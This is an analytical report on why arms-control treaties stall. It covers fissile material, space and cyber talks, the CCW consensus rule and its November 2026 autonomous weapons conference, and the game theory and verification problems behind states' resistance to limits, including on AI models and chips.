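The members could agree on the mandate because it left open the hardest question, whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Pakistan wanted them included, since a ban on new production alone would preserve India's lead. India and most of the established nuclear powers wanted to limit only future production. The mandate let any delegation raise the question once negotiations began.

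A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, but the conference, which has to renew its committees every year, did not renew it. China and Russia wanted parallel talks on space weapons, which the United States refused. In May 2009 the members approved a work program that included the negotiation, but Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out. Bennett blames both India and Pakistan, each of which believed the treaty would favor the other, and adds that inspections would have been extremely expensive. But Pakistan has been the main public opponent since 2009.

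The General Assembly set up two smaller groups, which met in 2014–2015 and 2017–2018, to work out what a treaty might contain. By then the United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced that they no longer produced fissile material for weapons. These voluntary commitments achieved part of what a treaty would, but they do not bind India or Pakistan, and any of the four governments can withdraw its commitment.

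### Weapons in space

Space already has one arms-control treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites.

The Geneva conference put an arms race in space on its agenda in 1982 and set up a committee on it in 1985. The committee's mandate was only to "examine" the issues, and it met each year until 1994 without negotiating. The United States and the Soviet Union also failed to reach an agreement at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik. The two leaders came close to a deal on eliminating nuclear weapons, but President Reagan would not give up a planned space-based missile defense system, according to *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013), a dissertation on why such negotiations succeed or fail.

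In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the draft would not stop countries from building ground-launched missiles to attack satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021.

Britain has led a different approach since 2020, based on norms of responsible behavior. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than thirty other countries followed. A UN working group on such norms ended in 2023 without an agreed report.

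Governments voted almost unanimously for preventing an arms race in space, but they disagree on whether to begin with rules on weapons in orbit or rules on conduct. In 2025 the General Assembly supported norms of responsible behavior by 168 votes to 6, with 2 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. A resolution favored by Russia and China, against being the first to place weapons in space, passed by only 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions.

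### State conduct in cyberspace, and the contrast with cybercrime

Russia first brought the security of computer networks to the UN General Assembly in 1998, and the Assembly adopted Russia's resolution that year without a vote. Since 2004 governments have discussed the subject in eight successive UN groups, six of them small groups of experts and two open to every member state. Six of the eight groups agreed on a report, so in one sense the talks have been productive.

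The 2013 report stated that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 report added eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, and should not attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. In 2021 all UN members endorsed this framework. In July 2025 they agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, and the General Assembly approved the decision without a vote.

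None of these reports created a new binding rule. Russia has long wanted a treaty, while the United States and its allies have argued that existing law and the voluntary norms are enough. They also suspect that Russia would use a treaty to justify controlling information at home. The autonomous weapons talks could end up the same way, with regular meetings and an ever more detailed text but no binding rule.

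The UN convention on cybercrime, by contrast, took only five years. Russia again made the proposal, and the General Assembly approved it in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States and the European Union's members voted against the proposal but then took part in the negotiations, which ran from 2022 to August 2024. The Assembly adopted the convention that December without a vote. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

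One reason for the difference is that the mandate asked for a convention from the start and allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The subject was also easier. The convention requires governments to criminalize certain acts by individuals and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It does not limit what armies and intelligence agencies may do to foreign networks, so a government could get help with its own investigations without giving up a military capability. Human rights groups object that it gives governments too much help, including with surveillance of critics. Still, its adoption is evidence against the idea that digital technology changes too fast for treaties.

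### What larger datasets show

Thirteen cases that people remember are not a random sample. Even if they were, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 42 to 87 percent. Larger datasets help, but they measure different things.

Nelson examined 43 arms-control negotiations between 1945 and 2010 and found that 35 (81 percent) ended in an agreement. Negotiations among more than two states succeeded in 19 of 22 cases, slightly more often than those between two. About three quarters of all the negotiations ended within four years, with or without an agreement. Of those that took between four and ten years, only about half reached one. Three of the eight negotiations on weapons and warfare at sea and in space succeeded.

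These figures leave out much of what matters for autonomous weapons. Nelson excluded negotiations driven by humanitarian groups, including those on landmines, cluster munitions and the CCW, and any in which the United States did not take part. The coding software could not handle more than 55 negotiating states, and the CCW has 128 parties. The list also omits the talks on fissile material and includes some agreements that are not legally binding. Nelson measured duration from the start of negotiations, which have not yet begun for autonomous weapons.

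Other datasets cannot show how often talks fail because they contain only completed agreements. For example, all ten of Bennett's treaties were adopted. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Both conditions apply to the CCW. In Simonelli's dataset of 168 multilateral agreements, which Nelson also describes, security talks tended to last longer when outside mediators were involved, while talks on other subjects tended to be shorter, perhaps because governments call in mediators when a security dispute is already difficult.

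*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) avoids part of this problem by starting with technologies instead of negotiations. It lists 24 kinds of weapon or weapon platform, including some that states never tried to limit, and divides the history of these weapons into 29 episodes. States reached at least one agreement in 22 of the episodes, though in three of those 22 the victors in a war imposed it on the losers. This measure is generous because a single agreement can make an episode of more than a century count as a success.

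In four of the remaining seven episodes, states considered limits but did not agree on any. The four are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, and long-range rockets before 1970. States can still agree on limits later if the technology changes. The superpowers agreed to limit rockets in the 1970s, after military missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian launchers.

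Political change can have the same effect. Chemical weapons had been on the agenda for thirteen years by 1981, and the test ban by 1992, but neither had a treaty or the mandate that later produced one. Governments finished the chemical weapons treaty in the early 1990s, just after the Cold War, a period Bennett calls the most receptive for arms control. They finished the test ban in 1996. Besides autonomous weapons, five subjects in the first table had no treaty after thirteen years. Only two of them, chemical weapons and the test ban, have one now.

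### How far "rarely" is justified

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare historically". Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. This is compatible with Nelson's 81 percent, because Coe and Vaynman compare agreements with all the arming that states do, while Nelson compares them with negotiations that governments chose to begin.

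The thirteen cases also leave out issues that never reached an agenda, and talks that fail early are easy to forget. Few people remember the treaty on radiological weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed in 1979. Adding five failed cases to the thirteen would lower the success rate from 69 percent to 50 percent.

Most well-known arms-control talks have produced binding rules, and formal negotiations usually end in an agreement. The claim that binding rules are rare is much stronger for recent subjects, or if we count only rules that the leading military powers accept. Four treaties in the first table are in force for the United States, Russia and China, covering nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. All four subjects were on an agenda by 1986.

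Seven of the thirteen subjects reached an international agenda after 1990. Four of them produced treaties, but none of these binds all three countries, and the other three subjects have no treaty. The nearest exception is a 2003 CCW protocol that all three countries have accepted, but it mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war and does not ban any weapon.

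## How does the consensus rule let a few states stop the rest?

The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a text. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, in The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the conference did not open negotiations.

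Opponents of a treaty rarely have to reject it outright. They can hold up the agenda, put disputed words in brackets or say they have no instructions from their capital. In the last hours, when other delegations are worried about leaving without an agreement, opponents can propose a weaker verb.

### What consensus requires

Under consensus, a text can pass without unanimous support. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain that a state can dislike a text but let it pass, then put its reservations on record or "dissociate" itself from particular paragraphs. In July 2025, for example, a UN report on cyber security passed by consensus even though the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs, mainly because they mentioned gender and the UN's development goals.

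The legal basis for consensus in the CCW is weak. Article 8 requires the parties to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself. States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980, and diplomats have followed that model ever since. But *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) points out that the 1980 delegates went without a vote because they could not agree on a voting procedure. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that this failure to agree had not created a rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure.

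The conference's own rules do not settle the question. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires the conference to take decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention", so the same ambiguity remains.

The expert group has less freedom. Its 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted, required it to formulate its elements "by consensus", and the 2026 mandate repeats the condition. The parties would have to change the mandate before the group could vote.

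### The arithmetic of 128 vetoes

Suppose that each of the convention's 128 parties accepts a text with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is *p*¹²⁸. If *p* is 0.99, that chance is about 28 percent. If *p* is 0.95, it is about 0.14 percent. For an even chance of consensus, each state would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to accept.

A two-thirds majority is far easier to reach than consensus. It takes 86 of the 128 states, and if each were 75 percent likely to agree, the text would pass about 98 percent of the time.

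Governments do not decide independently. The 27 members of the European Union coordinate their positions, allies consult one another, and small delegations often follow a larger one. If the 128 parties acted as ten blocs, each 95 percent likely to accept, the chance of consensus would be about 60 percent. Negotiators also weaken a text until the objections stop, which raises each party's chance of accepting it. The calculation is therefore less useful for predicting whether a conference will agree on something than for explaining why an ambitious draft rarely survives unchanged.

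One determined opponent matters more than all of this. If 127 states are certain to accept and the last is 5 percent likely to, the chance of consensus is 5 percent. Whether or not states decide independently, the chance cannot exceed the probability that the least willing state accepts, so winning over others cannot raise it past that limit unless that state also becomes more likely to accept.

It is also hard to tell how many states object. Ebo and Prizeman note that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, which then looks more isolated than it is. A government that shares the objection has no reason to voice it and take some of the blame.

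### Blocking a meeting before it starts

A conference normally adopts its agenda and rules of procedure before it debates anything, and in the CCW both need consensus. Russia has used this requirement repeatedly. At the 2021 Review Conference it refused to set aside even one day for talks on incendiary weapons, and it objected again at the 2022 annual meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) quotes a complaint from Ireland, which had proposed the talks, that consensus was giving "the power of veto to a small number of states".

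In 2023 the parties could not confirm their rules of procedure. A year later Russia would confirm them only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally instead, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. In a joint paper for that meeting, Australia (2025) and 49 other states said they were "deeply concerned" about attempts to exclude observers.

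The dispute returned the week before the 2026 Review Conference. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that the annual meetings under the protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end.

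The main target of the conditions was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and Germany said they would undermine the powers of the chair. The United States also objected, although it agreed with Russia in opposing a treaty.

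### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November, with Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland presiding. Delegates had three competing proposals for the expert group's next mandate. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compares them with the final decision.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
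|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

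In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it more easily as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if forces used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The mandate it proposed would have lasted five years.

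The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Their paper of 13 November argued that the parties should settle the remaining disputes by negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press (ABC News: *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

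A large majority of states supported negotiations. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in the General Assembly's First Committee to call on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, while China and eight other states abstained.

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The conference had to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining took place in private. According to Løvold, a clear majority early in the week supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

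By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded all the operative parts of the 2028 proposal. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, often with an alternative beside them. Any delegation can add brackets, which stay until everyone agrees to remove them. Here the alternatives were "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". Another disputed sentence suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

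Løvold's account of the next thirty hours or so gives this sequence:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol | – |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | The text would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol | "Framework" had gone |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | A protocol was now only the expected result |
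| Later still | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption had gone |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentioned binding elements |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had sent no instructions that would allow "negotiations" of any kind. This position is hard to argue with because the delegate cannot concede the point, and other delegations cannot check the claim or easily reach the officials who could change the instructions. The claim may have been true, since ambassadors do need permission for such decisions, but its effect on the talks is the same even if it was false.

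The late hour helped Russia because the two sides had different things to lose. The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so without a new one the group would not have met in 2027. Treaty supporters wanted at least to keep the work going, and each concession seemed better to them than a collapse. A diplomat from one of the supporting countries told Reuters afterwards that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

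But the opponents also wanted the group to continue. Russia had said it wanted a forum for discussion, and the United States had proposed five more years of work. If the conference had collapsed, the majority would have had a stronger reason to write a treaty elsewhere. That may explain why the new mandate is somewhat stronger than the old one. The group now has to write an instrument instead of a list of elements, and its deadline is three years earlier than the one the United States proposed.

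### What the conference decided and left open

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the conference endorsed the elements the expert group agreed on in September and gave the group two years to turn them into an instrument. The instrument should set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The group must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing further.

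The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. The group will meet for another ten days in 2028 and then send its report to that year's annual meeting. Ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700. The parties also agreed to add one full-time post to the small office that supports the convention.

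The largest open question is whether the instrument will be binding. The group has to recommend a legal form in its 2028 report, but it adopts reports by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a protocol. Even if the group recommends a protocol, the parties must then agree to it, again by consensus.

The content is also unsettled. In a paper for the conference, the ICRC asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. The September elements include neither ban. The mandate no longer includes the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", but the decision does not rule them out. Thöni told the news agency AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

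### How far other sources support Løvold's account

Løvold included details that news agencies left out, but he was writing for an organization with a stake in the result. The main events are well supported. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention was working. The document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

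Thöni confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", without naming them. Reuters reported that negotiators spent hours arguing over a handful of words and that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. The account of the drafts between Friday afternoon and 3:30 on Saturday is less certain, because the meetings were closed and it comes mainly from Løvold and the delegates he spoke to. He marks both the claim about missing instructions and the claim that Russia objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as hearsay.

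Some of his conclusions go too far. He writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, but the United States had asked for an explicitly non-binding document and did not get it. He also says that the instrument has "no clear content", although the decision gives it a subject and the September elements as a basis. In his headline, he blames both countries for the failure, but he describes only Russian objections from the last hours. The American position still mattered, because there would have been no mandate for a protocol if only Russia had changed its mind.

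The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", Jurist reports, while the ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, because the decision went further than the 2023 mandate but fell short of what most states had wanted.

### The proposal to vote

Rosert and Sauer suggested in 2020 that campaigners should press the CCW's parties to vote instead of taking the issue elsewhere. A year later, Rosert proposed that the parties still seek consensus first, but that two thirds of them could decide if they failed to reach it. She chose two thirds because it would show broader agreement than a simple majority and break less with tradition.

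Rosert argued for staying in the CCW partly to preserve confidence in the forum. Governments had already gone outside it to ban landmines and cluster munitions, and she feared that after another such failure, delegates would trust the forum too little to cooperate there. She added that opponents may gradually adjust their positions as they hear the same arguments year after year, and that this effect would fade if supporters met on their own.

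A vote in November 2026 would probably have been close. Two thirds of the parties is 86 states. Stop Killer Robots lists 98 states as supportive or "open", but some may not belong to the convention. Of the 76 states ready to negotiate in September, 70 were parties. If the proportion is similar among the 98, about 90 are parties, so the vote could have failed if a few governments that are "open" to negotiations would not vote to start them against American wishes.

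It is also unclear how the parties could introduce voting if a state objects. Rosert argues that a majority would be enough for such a procedural decision and cites Rule 18. But that rule sets a quorum, the number of states that must be present, not the number that must agree. The conference can amend the 2006 rules by "a decision of the Conference", which also leaves unclear how many states must agree.

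A bold president might get around the consensus rule by ruling that a vote is in order. Under Rule 20 of the 2006 draft, a president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the conference overrules it. If overruling it also took consensus, the opponents could not reverse the ruling by themselves. But they could still refuse to recognize the result or walk out, and the 2026 conference had not adopted any rules for a president to apply.

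Supporters of consensus think a walkout would do more harm than a slow process. Ebo and Prizeman credit the consensus rule with bringing militarily important states into the CCW, including some that doubt the need for new rules on autonomous weapons. But they add that it has made substantive progress difficult. In 2024, Japan's government likewise wanted all the countries with advanced technology to take part, and argued that rules would not be effective without agreement among them. Rosert accepts that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all agreed to.

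This argument is weaker for a CCW protocol than for most decisions, because Russia could lose a vote, decline to join the protocol and have no new obligations. It would lose only the power to stop other states from using the convention to make rules for themselves. The argument is stronger for the drafting stage, because Russian and American officials know what their own forces can do, and their states might later join a protocol they helped write.

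Experience elsewhere suggests that a voting rule changes little if governments are unwilling to use it. The review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may decide by a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay. Ebo and Prizeman found that no conference had ever done so, because most governments consider an outcome without consensus politically weak. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without a substantive result.

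A UN program against the illegal trade in small arms is a more encouraging precedent. Its rules also allowed voting, but for years nobody voted. In 2018 two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition, and the United States asked for separate votes on them. The meeting kept the paragraphs and adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. Later meetings returned to consensus. The document was not a treaty, though, so the objectors had less at stake.

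### The rule or the opposition behind it

The Arms Trade Treaty gives the clearest evidence that the decision-making rule can matter by itself. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. A few days later, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly. The same three states voted against it, but the Assembly adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

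None of those three states was a leading military power, and neither is Pakistan, which has held up talks on fissile material in another consensus body. The consensus rule still let these states stop texts that most of the major powers accepted or wanted to negotiate, so it does more than reflect the distribution of power.

The rule also lets a government use one subject to gain something on another. Russia's quarrel with the European Union over Ukraine disrupted two meetings on mines and explosive remnants before it reached the conference on autonomous weapons. Russia's opposition to limits on autonomous weapons does not explain those earlier disruptions. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from "an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible", which makes it easy to exploit.

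But consensus does not always prevent binding rules. In 1995, under the same practice, the CCW banned blinding laser weapons, a ban the major powers were willing to accept. That protocol had 111 parties by May 2026. A vote does not remove the opposition, either. India refused to accept the nuclear test ban in 1996, so its supporters also took that treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it despite India's vote against it. The treaty cannot enter into force without India, which has not even signed it.

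The consensus rule is probably the main reason that negotiations on autonomous weapons have not begun, since a two-thirds vote might well have started them in November 2026. American and Russian forces face no new limits mainly because their governments oppose such limits, and both could refuse to join a treaty under any voting rule.

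## Why do states that lead in a technology resist limits on it?

A government may want every state to give up a weapon and still refuse a treaty that requires it, because if it complied and a rival cheated, it might not find out until a war. Governments that lead in a technology may also expect to win an open competition, so they have less to gain from a limit.

### The incentive to cheat

Suppose two rivals decide each year whether to respect a limit on some weapon. If one arms secretly while the other complies, the state that arms gets a payoff of 5 that year and the other gets 0. If both comply, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1. In any single year a state does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and end up with 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

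The result can change if the rivals face the same choice every year. Suppose a state that discovers cheating arms permanently in response. The cheat then gets 5 a year until its rival detects it and 1 a year afterward, instead of 3 every year. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which measures how much a government values next year's payoff compared with this year's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

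If *d* is the discount factor and *n* is the number of years before detection, compliance has a total value of 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating has a total value of (5 − 4*d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore holds if

*d*ⁿ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Years before detection | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would comply if its rival could detect cheating within three years, but not if detection took four. Verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement, matters in this model because it speeds up detection.

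The payoffs are invented, but changing one shows why a leader is harder to persuade. A state that expects to do well in an open race might value mutual arming at 2.5 instead of 1. The minimum discount factor at which it will keep to the treaty then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, or to about 0.95 if detection takes four years. If it values the race at more than 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, it will refuse the treaty however good the inspections are. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully ask how to enforce it.

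### Holding out for better terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a more general version of this condition and adds an earlier stage, in which the states choose between possible agreements. Both prefer any of these agreements to none, but they disagree about which is best. Each waits for the other to concede, and both go without the benefits of an agreement in the meantime.

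Fearon's main result is that governments that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat on an agreement but have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they may have to live with those terms for decades. In his numerical example, the better terms are worth 1 a year to a state, the worse terms are worth 0, and each side loses 5 a year without an agreement. If governments discount the future by 10 percent a year, they take one year on average to agree, even in the slowest equilibrium. If they discount it by 2 percent, they take five years on average in that equilibrium.

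In Fearon's bargaining model, reducing each side's loss from having no agreement from 5 to 1 lengthens the average wait from one year to five. This probably matters especially for autonomous weapons, because a state that is ahead loses little while the talks continue. If neither side knows how much the other is losing, the state that loses less holds out longer and gets its preferred terms.

The main historical example is the early Cold War. American officials said they could not accept arms control without inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. But in a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". He thought the arms race was expensive and the Soviet Union would have to back down first.

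Fearon uses such cases to illustrate his argument, not to test it systematically. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials in the same period preferred the arms race to any agreement they could have reached. Fearon's mathematical argument also depends on only two agreements being possible. If states can propose compromises, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether patience causes delay.

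The model also predicts that when governments expect an agreement to be unenforceable, they may discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague for political reasons or not negotiate at all. The CCW's work on autonomous weapons looks somewhat like the second response, since none of the five parts of the December 2025 draft dealt with verification. But treaties on the conduct of war often leave compliance largely to each state, so the omission does not prove that the talks were insincere.

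### Inspections that reveal too much

States often refuse better inspections, even though these could deter cheating, because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to deter cheating without giving the other side a military advantage. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

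Fear for Saddam Hussein's safety may explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The security service that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out of the presidential palaces, but most American officials took its refusal as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

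Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain objected to inspections because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

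Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only three of them. Also, a government that opposes a treaty for other reasons can cite the need for secrecy as an excuse.

### Technology with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* builds on this argument with two measures of how severe the problem is for a given technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection a treaty needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors learn more secrets when they examine a widely used technology.

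| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships: treaties that relied on intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970: no treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used in both the military and the civilian economy, and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Five of their 29 historical episodes fall into this category, and states reached an agreement in only one of them, on biological weapons.

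The failed American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example of why states that lead in a technology resist limits on it. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In the first round, in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, and the Americans could not find a way to show that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much about American systems.

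The superpowers' relations were also poor for much of this period, so technology was not the only obstacle. Five episodes are too few to show that talks in the dead zone must fail, but nuclear power is a useful comparison. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, yet many governments accept inspectors there because the inspectors learn little about the rest of the country's armed forces.

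### Software, chips and data centers

Autonomous weapons have both problems that define the dead zone. Sauer (2021) points out in *Stepping back from the brink* that nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. Its sensors, software and launcher may also be in different places. A software update could remove the need for an operator's approval without changing a drone's appearance, so a rival might not detect the change until a war. An inspector who could examine the code would learn how the weapon recognizes its targets, and therefore how to deceive it.

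Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should limit what others do with such technologies instead of what they possess. This works well for some conduct, such as destroying a satellite, because other countries can track the debris. It is less helpful for autonomy, because an observer can see what a drone hit but not whether a person chose the target. The weapon's records might show this, but the state that used the weapon would control them.

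The software of large AI models is at least as hard to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the same model can draft a legal brief and then help with a phishing attack, with no change an inspector could see. They expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts hold the United States to it. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing the argument about inspection, and that its ideas and structure came from a conversation between one of them and the model.

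A limit on computing capacity may be easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and satellite images can show a large data center's buildings, power supply and cooling equipment. But inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether the computers are training a weapon system or a shopping assistant. They would have to measure how the chips were used without learning the company's or the army's secrets.

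Dodge and Hochberg doubt that even chips are easy to track. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. At least eleven Chinese organizations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Yet Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny chips to China, which requires tracking them. Export controls do have the advantage of not requiring China's agreement.

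Even with perfect monitoring, states would still have to agree on what the limit should be. The United States has far more computing power than China, so an equal cap would require it to give up more, but a cap that preserved the current ratio would make China's disadvantage permanent. Fearon describes this kind of dispute over terms.

### The positions of the main military powers

The head of Stop Killer Robots counted only about a dozen governments that oppose a binding rule on autonomous weapons, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). They most often argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so they say a new treaty would either repeat it or add restrictions nobody has shown to be necessary.

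In a 2019 working paper, Russia called for "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms". In May 2023, a Russian diplomat told states that wanted to guarantee human control, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different" (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

Both recent US administrations have preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 31 countries had joined by November. In 2026 the Trump administration also proposed a non-binding document to the CCW, but it is much more hostile to international discussions than its predecessor.

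In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a similar one on 6 November 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. American diplomats objected that the resolution, which did little more than arrange three days of talks, might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also opposed a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. That resolution passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

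The change of government explains the United States' changed vote better than its technological position does, because the country was already a leader in military AI in 2024. Hiebert reports that in January 2026 the defense secretary issued a strategy for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI.

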